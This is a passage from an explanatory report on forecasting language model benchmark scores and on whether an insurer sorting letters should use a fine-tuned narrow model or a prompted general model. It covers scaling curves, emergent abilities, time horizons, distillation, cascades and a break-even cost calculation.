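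A larger test would help somewhat. Distinguishing 28.6% from 27.2% with reasonable confidence takes more than 4,000 questions per model, and the forecaster is still assuming that the scores follow one of these three curves.

### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested the method in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using 36 model sizes from 11 families that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. It fitted S-curves to only the weaker models' scores, then compared the predictions with the stronger models' actual scores.

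Predictions of the average score over a whole benchmark, made one order of magnitude ahead, were off by 6 percentage points on average. More than half of the predictions for single tasks within a benchmark had errors under 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, particularly on tasks scored by multiple choice. The single-task predictions were still better than chance and better than using each task's past average. When all the available models did badly on a task, a steep later improvement was hard to predict.

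An average score hides sudden jumps in individual tasks if they happen at different model sizes. If ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100%, but at ten different sizes, their average climbs in steps of 10 points and looks fairly smooth. That smoothness doesn't help someone who cares about only one of the ten tasks.

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, reported a more pessimistic result. It used the published task scores of several model families to test whether tasks that improved a lot between a small and a medium model also improved a lot between the medium and a large one. For Gopher, a DeepMind model, the correlation between the two gains was about zero. It was also near zero with a different set of tasks and for Chinchilla. For PaLM, the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second.

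Several commenters blamed noise, because some tasks had only about 100 questions and the smaller models were often guessing. The author replied that pure noise should give a negative correlation. If the medium model gets lucky on a task, its gain over the small model looks too large and the large model's gain over it looks too small. Both sides have a point, as a simple model shows. Suppose every task improves at its own steady rate, these rates vary between tasks with variance *G*, and every score contains independent noise with variance *V*. The correlation between successive gains is then

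*r* = (*G* − *V*) / (*G* + 2*V*).

*r* is −0.5 if there are no real differences between tasks and 1 if there is no noise. A correlation of zero can arise when real differences and noise are equally large, so it doesn't show that a task's past is uninformative. But it would be odd for the two to be equal in one family of models after another.

Another commenter's explanation fits better. If performance on a task rises from chance to mastery over a fairly narrow range of model sizes, most of the rise can fall between two models, with almost none before or after. One of the post's comparisons jumped from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, a gap wide enough to contain the whole rise. The post is therefore weak evidence that progress is unpredictable in principle, but good evidence against the common shortcut of expecting the next release to bring the insurer another 10 points just because the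 last one did.

### Tasks that don't follow a line

Many researchers have reported that downstream scores rise linearly with a simple transformation of the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this holds across 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly improving.

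The simplest and most convenient kind of extrapolation was justified for only 39% of this set of well-known tasks. That is not the probability that a forecast succeeds, because the other tasks may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted an S-shaped breakthrough as irregular, whereas Epoch AI fitted S-curves from the start. A noisy task may also have a usable upward trend.

They also found that small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a line closely in another's. The groups had used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a different test, which of two training corpora looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. In one study, the pattern seemed to fail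 only because the models were too similar in loss for any trend to show. An insurer should therefore check a published curve on its own models and test before relying on it.

Predictions can be good for tasks where scores follow a regular pattern. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds prompt length to training compute as a predictor of scores. The prompts in its tests consisted mostly of worked examples. The formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for prompt length, and both terms level off as their inputs grow, so a shortage of either input limits the score. A third factor pushes the predicted score towards zero when the prompt is too long for the model.

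They fitted this to 12 versions of two Llama 2 models and then predicted the performance of five others, some much larger and some smaller. For translation into English from five languages, the errors ranged from 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. For common-sense questions, four of the errors were 10 points or less, and the fifth, for the small model Gemma 2 2B, was 26. The formula did reasonably well on the two larger Gemma 2 models. The fits also indicate that additional examples stop improving translation after the first few, but continue to improve arithmetic for much longer.

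### Sudden jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly have it. Such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models, and researchers have long disputed whether they are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the two sides. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to the jumps, with examples such as multi-step reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule, because pass-or-fail scores jump where the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

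*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes the mechanism. Suppose a hidden score rises slowly with scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark reports only whether *z* exceeds a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value of *s*, even though *z* rises smoothly through that point.

Long answers have a similar effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. Accuracy is then *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Someone who records only accuracy will see little of the early improvement in *p*, and then a sharp rise.

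The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two broad multiple-choice benchmarks with smooth measures, including the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and still found a sharp improvement that began when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, with the same training data and settings, the random numbers that start the training can alone determine whether performance jumps or climbs steadily as models grow. The probability that a model learns a skill may therefore rise smoothly with size, even if each model either has the skill or doesn't. If 10% of training runs at one size learn a skill and 90% do at the next size, a laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a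 jump. The evidence comes from toy models and from larger ones whose parameters the researchers partly reset, because training many large models from scratch costs too much.

A jump can matter in practice even when the scoring rule causes it. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct goes to the wrong account, so pass-or-fail is the right measure of whether the task is done. The smoother measure is better for forecasting. For example, the insurer may be able to see that the probability a model gives to the correct queue has risen from 5% to 30% over three releases, which is progress that the accuracy figure doesn't show if another queue still came first.

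### Models with the same loss

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that models with the same pretraining data and similar losses on it also perform similarly on many downstream tasks. This pattern is much more reliable than the trends for single tasks. Architecture, size and training settings matter surprisingly little once the loss is the same, but the choice of pretraining data matters a great deal.

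This supports Finnveden's use of loss, at least within a family of models trained on the same text, but it doesn't make performance on a single task predictable. Two models with a loss of 2.0 may be equally good at unscrambling letters, but we can't infer from this how well a model with a loss of 1.8 will do if nobody has trained one yet. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the match between loss and ability to compare designs, but note that the abilities themselves are often hard to predict.

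The match between loss and task performance also has exceptions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with equal loss and found that larger ones did better, by 2.0 to 6.9% on three artificial datasets. Performance also depended on the training method and on how many steps training continued after the loss had levelled off. These experiments used simplified data and tested models differently from most benchmarks, so they limit the rule more than they refute it.

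Even estimating the loss takes care. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible with 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Small models were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, much more so than large ones. Extending the fitted law also compounded small errors.

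Developers can use these results because they know their own data and losses, but an insurer usually can't, because companies often keep both secret. Even when losses are known, they aren't comparable between models trained on different data. The general models on sale are also trained further after pretraining, so models with the same pretraining loss can have considerably different scores.

### The best that a given amount of compute has reached

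Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, account for that further training by estimating an upper bound on benchmark scores. They collected scores for about 7,000 model versions, most of them fine-tuned by various people in various ways. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve of score against pretraining compute, so that about 98% of models with a given compute score below it. The curve estimates what a well-adapted model can achieve with that compute.

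At 10^24 operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the bound was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the bound kept rising because developers were finding better ways to train models without more pretraining compute.

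That stability is a little less impressive given that a flat line ignoring compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The checks also covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, and each period was a few months long, so they tested whether the bound holds over time but not whether it extends to much larger models.

Raw pretrained models were already close to the bound on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Sorting the insurer's letters by a page of house rules looks more like following instructions than recalling facts, so a trend in pretraining compute will probably miss much of the improvement that comes from adapting the model.

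### Predicting difficulty before any run

All these methods need somebody to have run a model on the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict a task's difficulty from its description alone. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions), including coding, web navigation and mathematics. From the record of which agents had succeeded at what, they first gave each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, using a standard formula from educational testing:

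P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

They then had a language model write out its reasoning about each task without attempting it. A statistical model predicted β from features of the text, such as how uncertain other language models were about each next word. When the statistical model was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399. On a benchmark left out of its training data, the correlation dropped to 0.225. Using only the length of the task description gave a correlation of about 0.1.

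If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, 0.399 corresponds to picking the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time, and 0.225 to about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. This may be useful to someone who has hundreds of candidate tasks and wants to run the most promising first, since Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the prediction uses about a twenty-fifth of the tokens of a full measurement. The prediction is far too weak to determine whether a particular task is within reach.

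They also warn that such predictors look better than they are when judged by how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, where 0.5 is chance, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote such a figure for a predictor that can't tell an easy task from a hard one.

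### Human completion time

Another way to measure difficulty is to time people. Krsteski and Meyer describe human completion time as a gold standard, and its best-known use comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the curve is

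P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. People often misread the horizon as the time for which a model can keep working. It measures how demanding the tasks are for people, and the model may finish them much faster or slower.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and the horizon at a higher success rate is much shorter. If a model's 50% horizon is four hours and *b* is 1, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person one hour and 99% of tasks that take about two and a half minutes.

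METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test set, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Scores near chance cause a similar problem at the other end of the curve.

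Unlike a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%, the horizon can keep rising as long as somebody can supply longer tasks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, including machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. The time a task takes people is a plausible guide to its difficulty for models among tasks of this kind, but a poor guide across different kinds of task. Counting zeros, for example, is quick for people and hard for many models.

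The formula can mislead when applied to the insurer's letters. With a horizon of 16 hours and *b* equal to 1, it predicts that a model will succeed at a two-minute task 99.8% of the time, but nothing about the letters supports that figure. The clerk is quick because she already knows the 40 queues and their exceptions, which a model would have to learn or be told. And where clerks disagree about the right queue, a model can't reach 99.8% agreement with them, however long its horizon.

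### A task that no benchmark covers

The insurer's task has no public benchmark, but the trends still support some inferences about it as long as current models can already do part of the work. Erdil and Epoch AI both set this condition for extrapolation.

The insurer can be fairly confident that broad abilities such as understanding ordinary letters will keep improving if developers keep scaling and refining their models, so it should hesitate to pay for an elaborate workaround for a weakness in general reading. The trends are much less informative about queue 17B and its special rules, because few benchmarks test anything like them.

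To get a numerical estimate, the insurer could start from public tests that resemble the task in input, format and kind of answer. Suppose it finds ten tests of sorting business texts into categories, on which a current model averages 86%, and a fitted curve predicts that the next model will average 90%. An error of about 6 points, as in Epoch AI's back-tests, would apply to that average, but the letters are a single task, so the spread between the ten tests matters more. If the predicted scores run from 75% to 97%, a realistic range for the letters is at least that wide, and wider if they differ from all ten tests in an important way, such as being handwritten.

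At a million letters a year, that range means 30,000 to 250,000 letters in the wrong queue. The project might be worthwhile at the lower figure but probably not at the upper one, so the insurer needs to test the model on its own letters before deciding. Testing a few hundred would narrow the range for today's model more than any further work on the curve.

Predicting when models will reach a given score is harder still, because the insurer would also have to forecast how much compute developers will buy and how fast their methods will improve. If current models already sort 80% of the letters correctly, the insurer can at least estimate a rough range of years in which models might reach 95%. If current models all score at about the level of guessing, the three curves in the table above fit equally well, and the insurer has no basis for naming a year.

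## Choosing between a narrow and a general model

Once the insurer believes current models can sort its letters, it has to choose one. It could give each letter to a general model, along with a page of instructions, and pay the developer by the token. Or it could pay up front for a narrow model that only sorts these letters, and then pay much less per letter. Forecasters face the same question on a larger scale, because automating a thousand tasks takes far more effort if each one needs its own model.

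### The case for narrow models

In a 2020 interview, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel said that specialised systems often outperform general ones, and that building two systems for two tasks is often easier than building one that does both well. At the time, researchers found it easier to make a program that played one Atari game well than one that played all of them. Garfinkel also pointed out that cells specialise in larger organisms and workers specialise in larger economies. The comparison is loose, since a worker may need years to learn a second trade, while a company can copy a trained model almost for free.

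Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had published a fuller version of this view in 2019. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, with automated research producing new ones as people need them.

The main reason to choose a narrow model for a language task is that it has less to learn. Sorting letters requires no knowledge of chemistry or poetry, so a model with fewer parameters may be enough. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters does about a tenth of the arithmetic of one with 70 billion.

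*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) shows, on a very small scale, that a model can benefit from having less to learn. The researchers trained tiny models to memorise invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. When training was short, a single model couldn't accurately memorise two books that shared only half their entries, or none. Accuracy was highest when the researchers spent 20% to 40% of the training on both books together, then trained a separate copy of the model on each. When the two books were identical, splitting the model wasted training.

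Finnveden, whose extrapolation of GPT-3 appears in the previous section, gave another reason in the discussion of his post. He argued that fine-tuning on representative examples is very powerful, especially for narrow tasks. Real tasks vary more than benchmark questions, and each example may be long, so the few examples that fit in a prompt cover little of the task. He expected that organisations could automate many tasks by fine-tuning long before they could by prompting, and saw no good reason for them to wait.

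This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Ten sample letters still leave at least 30 of the insurer's 40 queues without an example, but prompts can now be much longer. Finnveden was right that fine-tuning is important, but developers now do much of it before they sell a general model. They train the model to follow instructions, so a written rule can often replace a set of examples.

### The case for general models

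Garfinkel later listed some considerations in favor of a general model, beginning with scarce data. If a trillion Shakespearean sonnets existed, he suggested, the best way to build a sonnet-writing system would probably be to train it only on those. Shakespeare wrote only 154, so it makes sense to train a model on English in general first. The insurer has a similar problem with policy changes awaiting a reinsurer's consent if it has only a few hundred old letters about them.

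General training helps because what a model learns from one kind of text often transfers to another. For example, a translation model trained on many languages gets better at those with few translated examples, because it can use what it learned from the others.

A general model also handles unplanned tasks better. If a flood leads the insurer to open a new queue, a clerk can add a line to the prompt that afternoon. A narrow model needs examples of flood letters, which don't exist yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had the same problem with covid cases in 2020.

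Using one model for many tasks saves other work too. The insurer can have the same model draft replies by changing the instruction, with no second contract or connection to maintain. Garfinkel compared using several narrow models to three people cooking a meal together, who must spend some of their energy deciding who does what. He thought a supporter of Drexler's view would answer that automated research might eventually become very good at creating and coordinating narrow systems on demand, but he was unsure whether to believe this.

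The most important cost consideration is that someone else has already paid for the general model's pretraining. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) compares a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained from scratch with several others, including one adapted from Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model from Alibaba. Qwen3-1.7B had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the adapted model started with about 849 times the pretraining compute of the one built from scratch. The paper attributes much of the difference in the models' general ability to such gaps in compute.

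Pretraining is a reason to start from a general model, but the insurer can modify that model before using it. Garfinkel noted that his point about scarce data fits a future in which developers train general systems and then deploy narrower ones.

### Three ways to build a narrow model

People use "narrow model" for the results of three very different projects. An organisation can train a model from scratch on text from its own field, train an existing general model further, or use a large model to train a small one.

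Training from scratch is by far the most expensive option. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text (Platt and Nayak, 2025, *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*). Later that year, other researchers gave several of the same financial tests to GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and it did better on most of them. This shows that a newer general model can overtake an expensive specialized one within a year, but not that the financial text was useless, because GPT-4 was a much larger project.

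Further training of a general model costs much less. If the organisation has a large body of relevant text, it can continue the model's pretraining on that text before fine-tuning. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Brazilian model made this way. Its developers continued a general model's pretraining on general Portuguese and legal text, extended the length of document it could handle, and then fine-tuned it on instructions and people's preferences.

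Specialising a model can damage its other abilities. *Juru* (2024) continued the pretraining of an earlier Brazilian model on legal text. The model's accuracy on law exams peaked at 72.0% after 3.78 billion tokens, but its accuracy on general exams was highest, at 68.8%, before the legal training started. A model that only sorts letters can lose some general knowledge and still do its job, but the insurer would notice the loss if it later wanted the same model to draft replies.

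In the third approach, distillation, a large model produces answers and a small model learns to imitate them. Platt and Nayak distilled a model for questions about ship movements, such as which vessels near a port had changed course sharply. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to turn ship-tracking records into 21,543 questions with answers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them in 12 hours on one GPU. They estimate that the small model costs $8,400 a year to run, compared with $2.19 million for GPT-4o.

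The small model answered 75% of a hand-checked sample correctly, where an answer counted as correct if its numbers were within 10% of the reference. Two earlier attempts with other small models had failed. One memorised patterns without learning to answer the questions, and the other invented ship positions. An estimate for a distillation project should therefore allow for more than one attempt.

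### What specialised training adds

Comparisons between already trained specialist and general models are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in size, data and age. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with the same general models and giving each the same amount of further training.

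The team took four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on 58 billion tokens of ordinary Portuguese web pages, seen once. Other copies used the same compute to train on 8.4 billion tokens about law, medicine or accounting, repeated about seven times. To find the specialised pages, the team had GPT-4o rate a small sample for relevance, then fine-tuned a much smaller model to rate the rest. This is a form of distillation, and the task closely resembles sorting letters.

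The researchers tested the models on Brazilian professional exams. They scored each answer by the inverse of the probability the model gave the correct choice, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. The specialised models did better at every size in all three fields. The researchers had expected specialising to matter less as models grew, because a large model would have room for everything. In law, the general model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 1.6 times as much training as its specialised counterpart to reach its best score, and the 14-billion-parameter one needed 4.3 times as much.

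The specialised models did worse than the general ones on Portuguese exams in other subjects. This supports the finding, because a filter that had merely selected better-written pages should have improved those scores too. However, all the text came from one web collection, four sizes are few for fitting a trend, and the team chose each model's best checkpoint using the same exams on which it reported the results. The study also didn't include a model built from scratch, so it supports specialising a general model but not training a narrow one without that starting point.

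Seto and colleagues made that missing comparison. They divided a large web collection into 16 subject clusters, trained one model on all of it, then trained 16 copies of that model on one cluster each. If the shared stage uses *D* tokens and each copy trains on *D′* more, the total is *D* + 16*D′*. For the same total compute, the split models scored 1.5 to 2% higher on average over eight benchmarks than a single model of the same size trained on the whole collection. Split models with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.6% higher than a single model with 6.7 billion.

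Models with 1.3 billion parameters did much worse when they were specialised from the start, with no shared training. The best plan for that size used a little under half of the budget for shared training. The gains also depend on having all 16 models available and sending each question to the right one. With only two models in use, accuracy dropped by about 1 to 3 points. An organisation with a single task would train only one of the 16 models, and the 1.5 to 2% average gain doesn't predict the gain on that task.

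Specialised training can also improve the style of a model's answers before their content. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. A language model judge compared their written answers with those of the original models. Its ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. This difference could be chance, since the comparison was possible for only six models. However, ratings of clarity and helpfulness also levelled off well before ratings of factual accuracy. On a separate test that used marking schemes written by doctors, only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores.

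The insurer's model is easier to evaluate because a queue number is right or wrong no matter how well the model writes. If the insurer were adapting a model to draft replies, a manager could easily mistake fluent insurance language for knowledge of the policies.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on the same task

*Fine-Tuned "Small" LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Martin Bucher and Marco Martini, 2024) makes the comparison closest to the insurer's problem, between small fine-tuned classifiers and large prompted models. The tasks included identifying the sentiment of news articles and the positions of political parties. The small models consistently did better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which received instructions but no examples.

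Those general models are now several generations old, and a few examples in the prompt might have helped them, so the 2024 gap is a poor guide to the gap today. The likely cause of the gap still applies, however. Categories such as "supports the policy" depend on conventions that an instruction conveys only partly, and a model trained on thousands of labelled cases can learn where the people who defined the categories drew the boundary. The insurer's rules for queues 17B and 22 are conventions of the same kind.

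In translation, general models have done better against specialised ones. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's best-known annual comparison. In 2024, professional annotators placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, in the top group for most of the 11 language pairs. In 2025, the Chinese company Tencent entered a specialised system and reported first place in 30 of 31 language pairs on automatic scores. When people judged the translations for about half of the pairs, Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most of the pairs they judged.

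Translation suits general models unusually well, because pretraining text contains a lot of it and customers all judge it by much the same standard. The distinction between narrow and general models has also become less clear, since many of the strongest specialised translation systems, such as Unbabel's Tower models, began as general models and were trained further for translation.

Scores on related tests are not enough to choose between a narrow and a general model. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) report on a 7-billion-parameter medical model sold by their employer, John Snow Labs. The model averaged 88.2% on standard medical tests but correctly diagnosed only 24% of 915 difficult cases. When the company put it inside a five-stage procedure that extracted the facts, searched the literature and compared candidate diagnoses, it got 60% right, about 9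 points more than two leading general models.

These are a vendor's own results, and the general models apparently didn't use the same procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence for small models but better evidence about costs. The procedure used about 24,000 tokens per case, and the small model was only 35 to 45% cheaper than the general ones. A small model loses much of its price advantage if it needs many more steps.

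### Running costs

In the position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia argue that most requests inside an AI agent are narrow and repetitive, and that fine-tuned small models can handle them. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs one-tenth to one-thirtieth of the response time, energy and arithmetic of a model with 70 to 175 billion, though these savings don't translate directly into dollars. As a rule of thumb, they give 10,000 to 100,000 examples as enough for fine-tuning. The computing takes only a few GPU-hours.

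One of the two objections the paper presents is that a larger model of the same generation will always do better on a language task, however narrow, as the scaling laws seem to imply. Belcak and colleagues reply that those laws compare models with the same design and leave out fine-tuning, which can bring a small model up to the required standard. That is plausible for sorting letters, but it needs testing for each task, because fine-tuning improves large models too.

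The other objection is that shared servers may cost less than a small private one. A developer with many customers can keep its chips busy, while a company with one narrow model may leave its own idle and must also pay people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues accept that these costs could outweigh the savings in some cases and consider the matter unresolved.

Serving several users at once reduces the energy a model uses per token. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a recent Nvidia GPU. The GPU used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving 16 at once. The researchers are promoting a rival chip that nobody has yet made, so they have a reason to make GPUs look bad, but the benefit of serving more users at once is well established.

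At the insurer's volume, idle time could cancel the saving. A GPU rented at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year if it runs continuously, or about 1.8 cents per letter for a million letters. At the prices used in the next part, a general model costs about a third of a cent per letter. The insurer would therefore do better to rent the small model by the token from a company that serves many customers.

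Buying a cheaper machine is another option. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, estimate that models with about 24 to 32 billion parameters can run on a $2,000 graphics card, and that the card pays for itself within about three months compared with buying the same output from a commercial service. They assume that the card is in use throughout working hours and that the model writes two tokens for every one it reads. Commercial services charge more for written tokens than for read ones, and a model that sorts letters writes very few. With the insurer's mix of tokens and the paper's electricity price, the card would take about eight months to pay for itself.

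Pan and colleagues leave out the cost of staff and maintenance. One hour a week of a technician's time at $60 an hour costs $3,120 a year, nearly as much as the insurer would pay for the general model. A company that is legally required to keep letters on its own premises may still buy the card, but it is unlikely to save money.

### The break-even volume

The insurer can now compare the two options by calculating how many letters it would have to sort before a narrow model repaid its extra cost. Let *F* be the extra cost of building the narrow model, *c* the running cost per letter, *e* the error rate and *L* the average cost of an error, with *g* for the general model and *n* for the narrow one. Sorting *N* letters then costs

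general: *N*(*c*_g + *L e*_g)

narrow: *F* + *N*(*c*_n + *L e*_n).

Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *F* / [(*c*_g − *c*_n) + *L*(*e*_g − *e*_n)].

The denominator is the saving per letter, which is the saving on running costs plus the saving on errors. If this total is zero or negative, the narrow model never repays its cost.

Suppose each letter takes 1,500 tokens of input, about a third of them the letter itself and the rest instructions, and 20 tokens of output. The general model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so

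*c*_g = 1,500 × $0.000002 + 20 × $0.00001 = $0.0032.

The small model costs $0.10 per million input or output tokens, so *c*_n is $0.000152. It is about 21 times cheaper to run than the general model, which is within the range Belcak and colleagues give. Let *F* be $25,000, of which $10,000 pays clerks to check the labels on 10,000 old letters at $1 each and the rest pays for engineering and computing.

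If the two models are equally accurate, the narrow one saves $0.003048 a letter and breaks even after about 8.2 million letters. The insurer receives a million letters a year, so breaking even would take more than eight years. The narrow model is 21 times cheaper to run, but it is a bad investment here because the general model costs only $3,200 a year.

Suppose the general model puts 3% of letters in the wrong queue, the narrow model puts 2% there, and each mistake costs $10 on average in rereading, delay and complaints. The narrow model then saves another 10 cents a letter, which lowers the break-even volume to about 243,000 letters, or three months of post.

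| Assumptions | Saving per letter | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | $0.0030 | 8.2 million |
| Equal accuracy; the general model's price halves | $0.0014 | 17.3 million |
| Equal accuracy; the general model writes 500 tokens of reasoning per letter | $0.0080 | 3.1 million |
| Errors of 3% and 2%, at $10 each | $0.1030 | 243,000 |
| Errors of 3% and 2%, at $10 each; the general model's price halves | $0.1014 | 246,000 |
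| Errors of 3% and 2%, at $1 each | $0.0130 | 1.9 million |
| Errors of 2% and 2.1%, at $10 each | −$0.0070 | Never |

For the insurer, accuracy affects the result far more than the price of tokens. When the models differ by one percentage point in accuracy, halving the general model's price moves the break-even volume by less than 2%. At $10 an error, about 305 extra missorted letters per million, or 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, cancel the narrow model's entire saving on tokens. If it makes more extra errors than that, it costs more than the general model even if it costs nothing to build.

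To repay $25,000 within a year, the narrow model has to missort about 2,200 fewer letters than the general one, a fairly small difference of 0.22 percentage points. Measuring a difference that small takes a large trial, so the insurer may have to choose before it knows which model is more accurate.

Token prices matter more when the inputs are long. The ship-tracking questions that Platt and Nayak used averaged nearly 74,000 tokens of context, which costs about 15 cents per question at $2 per million tokens. If an error costs $10, a percentage point of accuracy is worth only 10 cents per question. Token prices also matter more when errors cost little, as in choosing which of a billion web pages to keep for training.

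The formula leaves out upkeep, which is mostly for the narrow model because it needs retraining when the letters change. If retraining costs $10,000 a year, a narrow model with equal accuracy never breaks even, since it saves only about $3,000 a year on tokens. A narrow model that is one point more accurate still breaks even, about ten days later than it would without retraining. The formula also leaves out the cost of having people check the output, which could favour whichever model better indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

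### Using both models

The insurer could also use a cascade, in which the small model reads every letter and passes the doubtful ones to the general model. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine ways of scoring a model's confidence in its answer. With the same budget, the best pair of models was on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

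Bouchard attributes the disappointing results for longer cascades to the confidence scores. A low score may mean that a question is hard for one particular model or that it is hard for every model. If it is hard for every model, passing it on costs money and often produces another wrong answer. Letters on which the clerks themselves disagree are probably hard for every model, and the insurer should send them to a person.

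Bouchard's models were all general, and the budgets were tight enough for price to matter. For the insurer, asking the general model about a letter costs a third of a cent, and an error costs $10. Passing a doubtful letter to the general model is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.032 percentage points. To decide, the insurer needs to know which model is more accurate on the doubtful letters. A general model that makes more mistakes overall may still be better at the unusual letters, because the narrow model has seen few examples of them.

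### Next year's general model

The break-even calculation treats both error rates as fixed, but developers release new general models several times a year. Suppose the insurer builds the narrow model, and a new general model then appears at the same price with an error rate of 2%. From then on, the narrow model saves only the 0.3 cents a letter in token costs.

If the new general model arrives after six months, the insurer has already saved about $51,500 and is $26,500 ahead. If it arrives after two months, the insurer has saved about $17,200 of the $25,000 it spent. The remaining $7,800 would take more than two and a half years to recover at the new rate. If the new model's error rate is 1.9%, the insurer should switch to it and write off the rest.

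The decision therefore depends on whether the narrow model can stay more accurate for at least about three months. This is more likely if its advantage comes from the insurer's own records, which no developer has, than if it comes from ordinary reading ability, which improves with each release. A general model can probably catch up on handwriting without the insurer's help. It can't learn the exceptions to queue 17B unless somebody writes them down or supplies examples.

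Small models improve as well. Belcak and colleagues cite a 1.7-billion-parameter model that matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. When a better small model appears, the insurer can fine-tune it on the letters it has already labelled, so the second version should cost well under $25,000.

Starting with the general model makes it easier to build a narrow one later. Belcak and colleagues recommend recording the requests and answers, removing personal information, grouping similar requests, and fine-tuning a small model on each group. At a million letters a year, the insurer would collect 10,000 examples in four days and 100,000 in about five weeks.

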